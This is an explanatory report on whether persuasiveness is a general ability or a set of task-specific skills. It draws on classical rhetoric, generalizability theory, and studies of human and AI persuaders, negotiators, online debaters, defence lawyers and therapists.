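# Is Persuasiveness One General Ability or Many Specific Skills?

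## What would it mean for persuasiveness to be one ability?

Persuasion is the use of communication to change what other people think or do. Advocates, canvassers, advertisers and preachers all practise it. *A Framework for the Study of Persuasion* (Druckman, 2022) follows the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe in defining it as "a successful intentional effort at influencing another's mental state through communication", made while the other person has some freedom to refuse. This definition excludes threats at gunpoint and unintended influence. In this report, the persuader is the person or machine making the effort, and the listener is the person addressed, whether in speech or in writing.

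People also talk about persuasiveness, a quality that some persuaders have more of than others. *The Illusive "Soft Skill"*, a blog post from The Perfect Response, describes a LinkedIn study that put persuasion next to creativity at the top of the "soft skills" employers want. Such a ranking makes sense if someone who persuades well in one setting tends to persuade well in others. Whether they do is an empirical question, and people have long had strong hunches in both directions.

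One hunch is that some people could sell anything. In Plato's *Gorgias* (in the 1925 translation), the rhetoric teacher Gorgias boasts that he has often talked a patient into surgery after the patient's own doctor had failed. He adds that a trained speaker would out-persuade a member of any other profession, on any subject, in front of a crowd. But when Socrates asks whether "the crowd" means the ignorant, Gorgias concedes that the orator will not be more convincing than the doctor among people who know medicine.

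The opposite intuition is that success depends on the match between speech and audience. In Plato's *Phaedrus* (in the 1914 translation), Socrates says a serious student of rhetoric should classify types of soul and types of speech, and learn which speech moves which soul and why. The Perfect Response post similarly calls persuasion less a skill than a context-specific capacity that advocates and their audiences share. In *Rhetoric*, Aristotle offers support for both views. He treats rhetoric as a single faculty that applies to almost any subject, but he also holds that a statement is persuasive "because there is somebody whom it persuades". He observes, too, that some orators are better with examples and others with enthymemes (arguments with a missing step that the audience fills in).

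### Measuring a persuasive effect

To study persuasiveness, researchers need to measure how much a persuader changes listeners' views. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, used a method that is now fairly standard. They recruited listeners online and asked each to rate their agreement with one of ten British policy stances. Each listener's score was the average of three items on a 0–100 scale. They then randomly assigned each listener either to a text conversation with a persuader or to a control group that chatted with an AI about a neutral, non-political topic. Afterwards everyone rated the same stance again.

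The control group is needed because people's ratings can change without persuasion, for example when they misremember their first answer or think a little harder the second time. Suppose the average rating rises from 40 to 48 among listeners who met a persuader, and from 40 to 43 in the control group. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups at the end, which is 5 percentage points (pp). Random assignment makes this comparison fair because only chance decided who met the persuader. A rise from 40 to 48 is 8 pp, but an increase of 20 per cent. In the Hackenburg experiment, 132 members of the public working as paid persuaders produced an average effect of 4.7 pp.

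An average shift of five points could mean that every listener moved by 5, or that one in ten moved by 50 and the rest did not move. It also measures only attitudes, meaning what people report thinking. In a separate study, the same team measured behaviour, using the share of a £1 bonus that listeners chose to give to charity, where one percentage point is an extra penny per listener. Druckman warns that behaviour does not always follow from attitude, so someone skilled at changing attitudes may not be skilled at changing behaviour.

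Listeners differ not only in their starting position but also in their prior commitment, which is how firmly they hold that position. Two people may both sit at 70 on the scale, though one cares little about the issue and the other has campaigned on it for twenty years. Druckman cites research that found firmly held attitudes harder to change, and other work that found persuasion regardless of how important or extreme the attitude was.

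The 4.7 pp figure was measured with these persuaders, these ten issues and these listeners, in typed conversation, with answers collected straight afterwards. Druckman's framework separates speakers, receivers, topics, message content, media, outcomes and settings for this reason, and he judges that the literature has produced few generalizable findings. Calling somebody persuasive in general is a claim about what stays the same when everything on that list except the speaker changes.

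### Three possibilities

Asha, Ben and Chloe are hypothetical people who each try to persuade large, comparable groups of listeners on three issues. The table gives invented effects in percentage points, in the order Asha / Ben / Chloe, under three accounts of what persuasiveness is.

| Issue | One general ability | General ability plus specialities | Unrelated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus lanes | 12 / 10 / 8 | 13 / 8 / 9 | 12 / 10 / 8 |
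| Sunday trading | 7 / 5 / 3 | 6 / 7 / 2 | 3 / 7 / 5 |
| Inheritance tax | 4 / 2 / 0 | 4 / 2 / 0 | 2 / 0 / 4 |
| Average of the three | 7.7 / 5.7 / 3.7 | 7.7 / 5.7 / 3.7 | 5.7 / 5.7 / 5.7 |

If persuasiveness is one general ability, people rank in the same order on every issue. If Asha beats Ben and Ben beats Chloe on bus lanes, they will finish in that order on inheritance tax too. If there is a general ability plus specialities, the ranking is partly stable. Asha is best overall, but Ben beats her on Sunday trading. If the skills are unrelated, the ranking changes from issue to issue. Asha still wins consistently on bus lanes, but that doesn't help predict how she will do on other issues.

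The distinction between general and specific abilities comes from research on intelligence. In the early twentieth century, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. He proposed that a general factor affects performance on every test, while specific abilities each affect performance on only one. Likewise, a general factor of persuasion would be a single ability that makes people who do well at one persuasive task tend to do well at the rest.

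In 1916, Godfrey Thomson objected that Spearman's evidence was weaker than it looked, because the same pattern of correlations would appear if the tests drew on large, overlapping sets of many small, independent abilities. Similarly, if Asha wins everywhere, something she has is useful everywhere, but it might be a bundle of separate things such as quick typing, broad knowledge and patience. A stable ranking justifies calling her generally persuasive, but it doesn't explain why she is.

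Researchers have found something close to what the unrelated-skills column describes in medicine. In the 1970s they expected to find a general method of reasoning that separated good diagnosticians from poor ones. According to Schmidt and Mamede (2020), in *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research*, students and experts used the same method, and a doctor's performance on one case did not predict performance on another, even within one specialty. The field named this "content specificity". Psychotherapy, which is nearer to persuasion, seems to have a milder version. *Therapist-Level Moderators of Patient-Therapist Match Effectiveness in Community Psychotherapy* summarises a growing literature in which many therapists have consistent strengths and weaknesses by type of problem. For example, one therapist might be reliably effective with anxiety and reliably ineffective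 with substance misuse.

### The same idea in symbols

The table's logic fits in one line. The effect in any encounter is a sum of parts:

effect = average + persuader + issue + audience + persuader-by-issue + persuader-by-audience + noise

or, for persuader *p*, issue *i* and audience *a*,

*Y*(*p*, *i*, *a*) = μ + *P*(*p*) + *I*(*i*) + *A*(*a*) + *PI*(*p*, *i*) + *PA*(*p*, *a*) + ε

μ is the average effect over all persuaders, issues and audiences. *P* is how far a persuader is above or below that average across all issues and audiences. *I* is how easy an issue is for everyone, and *A* is how easy an audience is for everyone to move. *PI* is how much better or worse a persuader does on an issue than we would expect from their general level and the issue's general difficulty, and *PA* is the same thing for audiences. *PI* and *PA* are interactions, meaning advantages that depend on the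 particular issue or audience and do not carry over to others. Noise, ε, is everything else, including the mood of the people who took part.

Asha's 13 on bus lanes in the middle column is the sum of four parts. The overall average is 5.7. Asha is generally 2 above that, and bus lanes add 4.3 for everyone, which makes 12. The remaining 1 is her speciality in bus lanes.

What matters for the one-or-many question is how much each part varies, and the usual measure of that is variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Call the variance of *P* the persuader variance. One general ability means that persuader variance is above zero and the interaction variances are nil. Unrelated skills means the reverse. The mixed case covers everything in between, which is a continuum, so the sensible thing to ask of real data is how large one variance is compared with the other. (All of them could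 also be near zero, if people barely differ as persuaders, and then there would be little to rank.)

Psychologists have long used this kind of model for tests, under the name generalizability theory. In *Enhancing generalizability theory with mixed‐effects models for heteroscedasticity in psychological measurement*, Rast and Clayson (2026) write a person's score on a task as the sum of a grand mean, a person effect, a task effect, and a residual that combines the person-by-task interaction with unexplained variation. To calculate how reliably a set of tasks ranks people, they divide the residual variance by the number of tasks and add the variance between persons. Reliability is the variance between persons divided by that total. The formula leaves out the task variance because, in this model, a hard task lowers everyone's score by the same amount and so doesn't change the ranking.

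### A worked example

Suppose that, for a fixed audience and ignoring noise for now, persuader variance and persuader-by-issue variance are both 4. Persuaders then typically vary by about 2 pp in general ability, and each persuader typically varies by about 2 pp from issue to issue for reasons specific to that persuader.

A persuader's scores on any two issues share only the general part. The shared variance is 4 and the total variance on each issue is 4 + 4 = 8, so the correlation across persuaders is 4/8, or 0.5. The ranking of persuaders on one issue would therefore predict their ranking on another, but only moderately well.

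Averaging each persuader's scores over ten issues leaves the variance of the general part at 4. The specialities are as likely to help as to hurt, so they largely cancel, and their variance drops from 4 to 0.4. The reliability of the average is therefore 4/(4 + 0.4), or about 0.91. If a second researcher tested the same persuaders on ten new issues, the two sets of averages would correlate at about 0.91, which most psychologists would take as a sign of a very good test.

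Both numbers apply to the same people. A ranking based on ten issues would be reliable but a mediocre predictor of performance on any one issue. The ten-issue average correlates at about 0.67 with the score on an eleventh issue, so it accounts for roughly 45 per cent of the differences between people on that issue. Even perfect knowledge of general ability would account for only half. If two persuaders' general abilities differ by 2 pp and specialities follow a bell curve, the weaker one will be more persuasive on about one issue in four.

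If persuader variance is 1 and interaction variance is 4, scores on two issues correlate at just 0.2, but an average over a hundred issues has a reliability of 1/(1 + 0.04), or 0.96. Averaging over enough issues gives a reliable general score even if general ability varies only slightly between persuaders, so a long test's high reliability is weak evidence that the ability matters much on any one occasion.

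Averaging over listeners requires the same care. Lees, Todd and Barranti (2023), in *Women, the intellectually humble, and liberals write more persuasive political arguments*, had nearly 600 Americans each write a political argument and gave the arguments to 3,131 judges, about 30 per argument. They report high agreement on the rank order, with a coefficient of 0.83, but that coefficient is for averaged ratings. If the average runs over those 30 or so judges, the formula above implies that a single judge's rating has a reliability of about 0.14. The averaged ratings may well show which arguments are better even though any one judge's rating is close to unpredictable. Each writer also produced only one argument, on a topic they chose, so the data cannot distinguish a writer who is good in general from one who picked a good topic or happened to pick the one topic they are good at.

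The example has so far ignored noise, the shifts in listeners' views that have nothing to do with the persuader. Suppose, purely for illustration, that noise adds a variance of 200 to each conversation. If a persuader holds one conversation on each of ten issues, their average has a reliability of 4/(4 + 0.4 + 20), or about 0.16, and rankings from two such rounds would look almost shuffled even though a general ability exists. With fifty conversations per issue, reliability rises to 0.83. A reshuffled ranking is therefore weak evidence for unrelated skills unless each persuader has had many conversations on each issue. Repetition is also the only way to tell a speciality from luck, because a single conversation per persuader and issue leaves both in the same residual.

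### Varying effects and varying rankings

In every column of the table, the average effect is 10 pp on bus lanes, 5 on Sunday trading and 2 on inheritance tax. Persuasion therefore works five times better on bus lanes than on inheritance tax in every column, and an observer who saw only the averages could not tell the columns apart. Studies often report that effects differ by issue, audience or setting. Such differences do not show that persuasion is many skills, because average effects can change while the ranking of persuaders stays the same.

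The gap between persuaders can also change in size from issue to issue without ever reversing. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI persuaders with human ones on each of their ten issues, and the AI led on all ten, by 3.0 to 9.6 pp. Some of that spread is presumably chance. Taken at face value, though, it is a statistical interaction, because the size of the advantage depended on the issue. A model like the one above would count it as persuader-by-issue variance, even though the better choice of persuader was the same on every issue. Interaction variance includes both changes in the size of a gap and reversals of it, and only reversals make it wrong to call one persuader better across the board. Anyone interpreting this variance therefore also needs to check whether the rankings change.

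The Hackenburg team's model has a term for each issue and a term for each persuader, but none for the two combined. That was reasonable because their purpose was to compare groups of persuaders. However, if one debater was superb on taxation and poor on transport, the model treated the difference as noise.

### One ability need not have one ceiling

Persuasiveness could be a single ability and still have a different upper limit on each issue. In the one-ability column, Asha is the best persuader on every issue, but she moves people 12 pp on bus lanes and 4 pp on inheritance tax. If the three persuaders represent everyone who might try, the most anyone can achieve is three times as large on bus lanes as on inheritance tax, even though a single ability determines who achieves it.

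Aristotle distinguished skill in persuasion from success at it by comparing rhetoric to medicine. He writes that the function of rhetoric is to come as near to success as each case allows, just as a doctor can give excellent treatment to a patient who will never be well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Rhetoric* describes the rhetorician as having a complete grasp of the method "though he is not able to convince everybody".

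Generalizability theory makes a similar distinction. Rast and Clayson separate decisions about rank order from absolute decisions, where the level of the score matters, and task variance enters the formula only for absolute decisions. Suppose the issues in the worked example have a variance of 25, so that they typically differ by 5 pp in how movable people are. The ten-issue average still ranks persuaders with a reliability of 0.91. But as a measure of how many points a persuader will shift people in general, its dependability is 4/(4 + 0.4 + 2.5), or 0.58, because the average depends so much on which ten issues the researchers happened to pick.

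A shared ceiling does not imply a shared ability either. If listeners already average 95 out of 100 on an issue, no persuader can raise that average by more than 5 pp, whatever their skills, because the scale stops at 100. The additive model has no such limit, so it adds Asha's full 2 pp advantage however little room is left. In real data her advantage has to shrink as the room runs out, and an analyst who fits the model will record this as a persuader-by-issue interaction, even though Asha may be as skilled on that issue as on any other.

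## Are some people reliably more persuasive than others?

A salesman with a strong record may just have had a good territory. To separate skill from luck, researchers need to watch the same people make many attempts to persuade listeners they did not choose. Hackenburg's team came closest to doing this for persuasion itself. Studies of negotiators, online debaters and defence lawyers cover longer track records, but persuasion is only part of those activities.

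### Five groups on the same ten issues

Hackenburg and colleagues built a web application that paired listeners with persuaders live. The two took strict turns, and a typical conversation had six turns and lasted 14 minutes. The team disabled copying and pasting, and persuaders could not type while they waited for a reply, so they had to compose every message on the spot. The team did not tell listeners whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

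Unselected members of the public achieved 4.7 pp, the lowest result among the human groups. To find better persuaders, the team ran a four-round online tournament with 1,154 entrants and brought winners into the main experiment. They also recruited canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had a median of about 10,000 career conversations, and debaters who had competed at world championship level. Some debaters later received coaching.

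| Group | People | Effect against control (pp) | Preparation and incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | Paid members of the public, unselected |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | Practice in the tournament, notice of the issues, a prize pool |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | £140 an hour, a week's notice, the same prize pool |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | About 90 minutes of practice, advance research, £1,000 bonuses on offer |
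| Coached elite debaters | 43 | 9.7 | The same, plus a coaching tool |

The best group moved listeners about twice as far as the worst. That is good evidence that some groups, prepared in some ways, persuade better than others. It is weaker evidence that individuals differ in talent, because the groups also differed in pay and preparation.

Before coaching, the debaters had received no feedback on how persuasive they were. The coaching tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their past results and see what the AI would have written at key moments. Their average rose from 8.3 to 9.7 pp, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. This result gives some idea of how much an already strong group can improve.

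The differences between groups also reflect only what listeners said right after the conversation. When the team contacted listeners again five to ten months later, the average effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4 percentage points, which was indistinguishable from zero. With an average effect that small, any lasting gap between good and mediocre human persuaders would be very hard to detect.

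### How much of one person's score is luck

The team also estimated how much persuaders differ within a group, using the standard deviation, which is the typical distance between an individual's true effect and the group's average. Pooled across the human groups, it was 0.7 pp. If that figure is right, a persuader who is better than five-sixths of their group moves listeners only about 0.7 pp further than the group's average member.

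The estimated variation among elite debaters alone was zero, because their scores varied no more than chance would produce. The team used the pooled estimate of 0.7 pp instead, as a cautious alternative. Tournament winners seem to have differed more from one another. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that 0.09 per cent of them would exceed the average AI's 13.9 pp. If the winners' scores follow a bell curve centred on 7.2 pp, that share implies a standard deviation of about 2 pp.

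These spreads look surprisingly narrow next to a raw table of individual results because noise widens the raw spread. The 56 elite debaters held 1,030 conversations, or about 18 each. If each conversation has a noise variance of 200, as in the earlier worked example, a debater's average over 18 conversations has a noise variance of about 11, so luck alone typically moves it by 3.3 pp. Even if all the debaters were equally skilled, the highest average among them would be expected to be about 16 pp, nearly double the group's true figure.

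Statisticians deal with this by shrinking each raw score toward the group average. The formula is

shrunken score = group average + reliability × (raw score − group average)

with reliability calculated as in the earlier worked example. Take a debater with a raw average of 18 pp in a group that averages 8.3. If true skill has a standard deviation of 0.7 pp, its variance is 0.49, reliability is 0.49/(0.49 + 11.1), or 0.04, and the best guess at the debater's real effect is 8.7 pp. If the standard deviation is 2 pp, reliability is 0.26 and the best guess is 10.9 pp. Either way, most of the apparent brilliance disappears. A persuader with several hundred conversations would keep far more of it, because the noise would be smaller.

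The estimate of zero for the elite debaters is compatible with either no individual differences or modest ones. With the same noise, 56 debaters whose true effects had a standard deviation of 1 percentage point would still produce an estimate of zero about one time in three. But the data do seem to rule out a group in which a few debaters are three times as persuasive as the rest.

The evidence is clearer on what the better persuaders did differently than on how much better they were. Claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation, predicted differences in persuasiveness among the humans as well as between humans and AI. Persuaders who said they relied mainly on stories, the listener's values or open questions did no better than those who relied on facts. So some of what the experiment measured as persuasive skill may be the ability to recall relevant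 facts and type them quickly, though this still counts as persuasion because listeners' attitudes changed.

### What a talent contest can find

Tournament winners beat random laypeople by 2.5 pp. How much of that gap could selection have produced?

In a bell curve, the average member of the top tenth is about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. If entrants' true abilities had a standard deviation of 0.7 pp, a tournament that picked out the top tenth without error would raise the average by 1.2 pp, so selection could explain only about half the observed gap. If the standard deviation were 2 pp, perfect selection would raise the average by 3.5 pp, more than the whole gap.

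Real tournaments select imperfectly, since some people advance because they met agreeable listeners. The expected gain from selection is proportional to the square root of the scores' reliability. With a true spread of 2 pp, if half the variance in scores is noise, the expected gain is 0.71 × 3.5 pp, or about 2.5 pp, which happens to match what the team observed. But with the noise figure used above, reaching that reliability would take 50 conversations per entrant. With fewer, selection would explain only part of the gap.

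The spread among the winners is also hard to reconcile with their lead over the public. Picking exactly the most persuasive tenth of entrants would leave a group with about 40 per cent of the entrants' standard deviation. If the winners' standard deviation was still 2 pp after perfect selection, the entrants' must have been almost 5 pp, and the winners should have beaten the public by more than 8 pp. They beat the public by 2.5 pp, so either the tournament sorted people loosely or the 2 pp estimate is too high.

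The winners also had advantages unrelated to talent. They competed for larger prizes, knew their issues in advance, and got practice from the tournament, though their only feedback was whether they had advanced. A cleaner test would give a random sample of entrants the same prizes, notice and practice, then measure how much of the 2.5 pp gap remained. Without that test, the gap is an upper limit on the effect of selection in this setting, unless the extra incentives made people less persuasive.

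### Negotiators and their partners

Negotiation researchers have been asking the same question for longer, and their early answers were more pessimistic. For decades, they tried to use personality and ability tests to predict who would negotiate well, and mostly found little. But those studies covered only the traits they tested, and people could still differ reliably for reasons nobody had thought to measure.

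In *Are Some Negotiators Better Than Others?* (2008), the organisational psychologist Hillary Anger Elfenbein and four colleagues had each participant negotiate with several partners to see whether the same people kept doing well. Having several partners per person allowed them to separate each negotiator's consistent effect from the partner's, using a statistical method called the social relations model. Differences between individuals accounted for 46 per cent of the variation in objective results and 19 per cent of the variation in how satisfied people felt. The 46 per cent share means that a person's results with two different partners would correlate at about 0.46, close to the earlier worked example in which general ability and specialities were equally large.

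The traits the team measured explained little of this consistency. Harvard's Program on Negotiation, in *Conflict Management and Negotiation*, reports that the main exceptions were a positive attitude toward negotiation and high expectations. But high expectations may be a result of doing well rather than a cause, since people who usually do well have good reason to expect to.

In a later meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones), however, Sharma, Bottom and Elfenbein found that cognitive ability, emotional intelligence and numerous personality traits predicted several kinds of negotiation outcomes. Pooling reveals small associations that a single experiment would miss, so the two findings can both be right. In 2021, Elfenbein still described the empirical results as relatively weak in *Individual differences in negotiation*, and argued that theories should start from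 the pair of negotiators instead of the individual.

Measuring what the pair contributes is difficult, because a good result from a single meeting could come from a good match or from luck. Repeating the negotiation doesn't solve the problem, because both sides remember the first one.

Elfenbein, Eisenkraft and colleagues (2018), in *On the relative importance of individual-level characteristics and dyadic interaction effects*, used twins to separate the effect of each negotiator from the effect of how the two match. One twin had a series of one-to-one negotiations while, elsewhere, the other twin negotiated with the twins of those partners. If Asha and Ben reach a more lopsided deal than their usual results predict, and their twins do too, the match between the two personalities is probably responsible. Neither pair has any memory of the other's meeting that could explain the similarity.

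The negotiations were distributive, meaning that one side's gain was the other's loss. The particular pairing explained more of the variation in economic results than the individuals did. But individual differences explained more than twice as much of the variation in how people felt about the negotiation as the pairing did. So people seem to be fairly consistent in how pleased they are with a negotiation, and less consistent in how much money they get from it.

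Twins don't resemble each other perfectly, which probably makes the economic finding more convincing. A general ability shows up in the data if one person resembles their twin, but a pair effect shows up only if both people in the pair resemble their twins. Imperfect resemblance should therefore hide more of the pair effect. If so, the true pair effects were even larger, relative to the individual ones, than they appear.

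This result may differ from the 46 per cent found in 2008 because the two experiments used different tasks. The 2008 task was a mixed-motive exercise, in which the parties could create value as well as divide it, and some people may be reliably better at spotting chances to create value. When the parties can only divide a fixed amount, much depends on whether the other person gives way. Negotiators' behaviour may be more consistent than their results. *Negotiator Consistency, Counterpart Consistency, and Reciprocity in Behavior Across Partners* (2023) reports extensive consistency in how negotiators act with different partners, and a more moderate influence of the partners.

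Success in negotiation is partly a matter of persuasion. A negotiator who convinces the other side that an offer is fair has persuaded them, but one who opens with an extreme demand, hides their impatience or is willing to walk away can get just as good a deal without changing the other side's mind about anything except the price. Unlike the persuaders in the Hackenburg experiment, negotiators also have to resist persuasion, so those who win consistently may just be stubborn. The negotiation studies are best read as evidence that social influence in general depends partly on the person, to a degree that varies a good deal with the task.

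### Debaters with a track record

Online debates provide a long history for each person, which laboratory studies rarely have. On the website Debate.org, users argued opposite sides of a question in writing over several rounds, and other users then voted. Luu, Tan and Smith (2019), in *Measuring Online Debaters' Persuasive Skill from Text over Time*, used the site's archive to ask whether debaters' past performance predicts how they do later.

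Most voters on the site had the same opinion after a debate as before it, and most favoured the side they already agreed with, so a debater could win by taking the popular side. Luu and colleagues instead counted only the voters who had disagreed with a debater beforehand but still rated that debater's arguments more convincing. The debater with more of these votes won. They also concentrated on debates between users who had each completed at least five debates, which left 1,284 users and 4,486 debates.

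Then they gave each debater an Elo rating, the system that chess uses. The gap between two ratings gives the probability that one player beats the other:

*p*(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^(0.0025 × (*R*(B) − *R*(A))))

A debater rated 1900 has a 36 per cent chance of beating one rated 2000. After each debate the winner takes 32 × (1 − p) points from the loser, where p is the winner's predicted chance of winning. The 1900-rated debater would therefore gain about 20 points by winning, while the favourite would gain only about 12.

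In the key test, Elo ratings based only on earlier debates predicted the winner of a new debate with some success. Combining the ratings with the style of a person's past debates worked better, and came close to a model that used the text of the debate being predicted. Forecasts were much worse for newcomers, as one would expect if past performance is informative. About half of the errors came from debates in which at least one side had no history.

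Debaters' past records predicted their next results, which is evidence of skill, but that skill changed over time. Luu and colleagues used each debater's final rating to predict the results of earlier debates. The predicted loser won significantly more often in the first fifth of a debater's career than in the last fifth. Recent debates also predicted results better than old ones did. The strongest hundred debaters wrote longer turns and cited more links as their careers went on, while the weakest hundred hardly improved. Practice may have helped only those who were already good, or the debaters who improved may have become the strongest.

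Their forecasts were about as accurate in politics, religion and philosophy as in other categories. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the same people won in every category, because debaters chose their own topics.

Results on the site also reflected both users' skill and their standing. Durmus and Cardie (2019), in *Modeling the Factors of User Success in Online Debate*, used the same archive to compare pairs of users who had completed the same number of debates. One member of each pair went on to win at least 70 per cent of their later debates and the other at most 30 per cent. Predicting which was which from their early win rates was right about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, so success does persist.

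Data on the voter network, meaning who had voted in whose debates, predicted success better, with about 70 per cent accuracy. This accuracy held even among users who had started badly, for whom early success was nearly useless as a predictor. Combining social and language features raised accuracy to 82 per cent for the full set of pairs. Durmus and Cardie suggest that people who engage widely with others may meet more diverse ideas and learn to argue better. Well-connected users may also attract friendly voters, or users may become well connected because they win. The study's measure of success makes the friendly-voter explanation more plausible, because it counts points from everyone, including those who agreed from the start.

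A simple feature, the number of words a user wrote, predicted the more successful debater about 70 per cent of the time, almost as well as the network did. That fits the Hackenburg finding about claim density, although a long argument isn't necessarily full of claims, and committed debaters may simply write more.

Neither Debate.org study measured persuasion in the sense used here. They had no control groups, and a voter who calls an opponent's argument more convincing may not have changed their opinion. The Luu team's measure comes closer because it requires praise from people who had disagreed, but it shows only that some people are reliably better than others at impressing an unsympathetic audience in writing.

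### Lawyers who draw their cases at random

Courts provide long records of lawyers' results in high-stakes cases, but good lawyers attract clients with strong cases, so a lawyer's winning record may reflect their clients. In Clark County, Nevada, which includes Las Vegas, the public defender's office assigned attorneys to hearing dates before anyone knew which defendants would appear. *The Luck of the Draw* (Abrams and Yoon, 2007) used this practice to compare 76 defenders across 11,866 felony cases.

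Defenders did not differ by more than chance in the age, sex or race of their clients, as expected if the lottery was fair. But the share of clients who went to jail or prison and the length of their sentences both varied between defenders by far more than chance would produce. Having a defender at the 90th percentile rather than the 10th cut a client's likelihood of incarceration by 14 percentage points. Overall, 39 per cent of clients served time. For sentence length, the article gives two incompatible figures for the same comparison, 1.2 months in its introduction and 5.8 months in its results. The average sentence was 7 months.

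Luck also inflates these gaps, as it did for the debaters. With an average of about 156 cases each and a 39 per cent incarceration rate, equally able defenders would still show a gap of about 10 pp between the 10th and 90th percentiles. If the 14 pp comes from raw averages, the true gap after removing luck is roughly 10 pp. By the same reasoning, the 5.8 months would fall to under 4. The difference between defenders is real, but a client who switches from a weak defender to a strong one should expect a smaller benefit than the reported gaps.

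In Las Vegas, a defender with ten years in the office obtained sentences 17 per cent shorter than a first-year colleague did, while the rank of their law school made no detectable difference. In a follow-up, *Understanding High Skill Worker Productivity Using Random Case Assignment*, Abrams and Yoon (2008) found that they could explain twice as much of the variation in sentences when they added the attorney's identity to the facts of the case and the defendant.

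Mikdash, Hoekstra and Oh (2026), in *Attorney Value-Added and Racial Disparities in the Criminal Justice System*, also found that lawyers differ, but reached a different conclusion about why. They examined 180 private lawyers whom a rotating list assigned to misdemeanour defendants in Travis County, Texas. Moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile of lawyer quality raised the chance of dismissal by 6 percentage points; overall, 53 per cent of charges were dismissed. The better lawyers were less experienced and less likely to have attended a top law school. Observable characteristics together explained little of the difference, so, as with negotiators, it was easier to show that some people were better than to explain why.

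A count of dismissals cannot show how much of the difference between lawyers comes from persuasion. In Las Vegas, trials were rare, so speeches to juries probably explain little of it. Abrams and Yoon found signs that defenders differed partly in how they handled plea bargaining, which involves persuading the prosecutor and also persuading the client to accept or refuse a deal. The Texas results likewise pointed to work before trial, such as dealings with prosecutors, in cases with more legal ambiguity. Persuading prosecutors and judges would be impressive, because they hear arguments for a living and are often already committed to a position. But a lawyer can also win by finding a missing witness, noticing an illegal search or filing a motion on time.

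A lawyer's record also depends on the support the lawyer receives. In Philadelphia, one in five murder defendants who could not afford a lawyer was randomly assigned to the public defender's office, and the rest received court-appointed private lawyers. Anderson and Heaton, in *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?*, found that, compared with the appointed lawyers, the public defenders reduced their clients' murder conviction rate by 19 per cent and the probability of a life sentence by 62 per cent. An office can give its lawyers investigators, colleagues and time, which help clients even if none of the lawyers is unusually persuasive.

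## Does skill at one kind of persuasion carry over to another?

A defender who gets good plea bargains in Las Vegas might be bad at raising money for charity. Consistent results in one job show only that a person is good at that job. Researchers could test for a general ability by giving the same people several persuasive tasks and correlating their scores, but few have done so. Most have asked easier questions, such as whether the same traits predict success at two tasks or whether the same methods work for both. The answers are informative, but they don't establish whether people who are good at one task are also good at the other.

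### Haggling and problem-solving

Barry and Friedman's *Bargainer Characteristics in Distributive and Integrative Negotiation* (1998) reported on two very different negotiations between business students. In the first, 184 pairs haggled over the unit price of an industrial commodity. Sellers were told to accept no less than $10 and buyers to pay no more than $35, so each pair had $25 to divide. In the second, 49 pairs played a shopping-mall developer and a store that might move in, and negotiated a clause about how freely the store could use or sublet its space. They could write any terms they liked, and clever terms could leave both sides better off.

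Barry and Friedman measured cognitive ability with the GMAT, an admissions test for business schools. In the haggling, scores correlated with a student's gain at only 0.09 for buyers and 0.02 for sellers, no more than chance would produce. In the mall negotiation, a pair's combined score correlated at 0.40 with the total value of the deal to both sides, and at 0.50 with two trained coders' ratings of how well the deal bridged the two sides' interests. Only 38 pairs supplied complete data, so these figures are rough. The 95 per cent interval around 0.40 runs from about 0.09 to 0.64.

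Extraversion, roughly how sociable and assertive someone is, showed the opposite pattern. It made no clear difference in the mall negotiation but was a handicap in the haggling. The average price was $18.01 when an extraverted seller faced an introverted buyer and $23.07 when the roles were reversed. Extraverts seem to have done worse from the start, because the other side's opening offer had more influence on their reply.

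The higher the developer's intelligence test score, the better the store did (a correlation of 0.50), while the developer did, if anything, slightly worse. Barry and Friedman's explanation is that smarter negotiators worked out what the other side wanted and provided it without giving up much, but failed to get more in return. Such a person may be excellent at finding an agreement but won't appear so if judged only by their own gains.

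These results show that different traits help in different negotiations, but not that the people who won at haggling would have lost at problem-solving. The strongest correlation between extraversion and haggling results was −0.26, which accounts for about 7 per cent of the variation. Some of the rest might come from qualities that help in any negotiation.

Later findings about intelligence have also been mixed. *On the role of personality, cognitive ability, and emotional intelligence* (Sharma, Bottom and Elfenbein, 2013) found that personal qualities were more strongly associated with negotiation results in real settings than in the laboratory, so classroom exercises may understate what these qualities contribute. But *Sense and sensibility*, a study of simulated negotiations between employees and recruiters, found no relationship between general mental ability and results. Negotiators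 who were better at recognising emotions created more value, and, as in the mall negotiation, the other side benefited.

Harvard Program on Negotiation's *In Negotiation, How Much Do Personality and Other Individual Differences Matter?* describes an experiment in which Elfenbein's team put nearly 150 MBA students into groups of four or five. Each student negotiated with every other member of the group, in a different simulation each time, including a merger and a car purchase. This looks like the 2008 experiment that found consistent differences between negotiators. If so, the same people tended to do well across different deals and partners, which is a fair amount of carry-over, although every task was a negotiation.

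### Debating and caring about the topic

Outside bargaining, extraversion can help. In *Source personality and persuasiveness*, Oreg and Sverdlik (2014) ran two-person debates with 95 participants. Extraverted people and those more open to new experience were more persuasive, while more neurotic people, meaning those prone to anxiety and worry, were less so. In a follow-up with 148 people that varied how involved participants were in the topic, the same traits mostly predicted persuasiveness again, but only when involvement was low.

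A plausible reason is that people who care little about a topic respond to the speaker's manner, while people who care a lot pay more attention to the arguments. Extraversion would then help with a casual audience, do little with an engaged one and cost money in a haggle over price. This pattern could reverse the ranking of two persuaders from one situation to another, which counts against a purely general ability. But each finding comes from a different sample, and nobody tested the same extraverts in all three situations.

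### Therapists and their patients

Therapists try to change how people think and behave, though therapy differs from political persuasion. Because they treat many kinds of problem and record the results, researchers can check whether a therapist who is good with one problem is good with others.

*Therapist effectiveness* (2011) compared the results of 696 therapists, who treated 6,960 patients, across several areas of symptoms and everyday functioning. A therapist's effectiveness in one area correlated poorly with their effectiveness in others. The paper suggests that therapists' competence may be specific to a problem rather than a single underlying skill.

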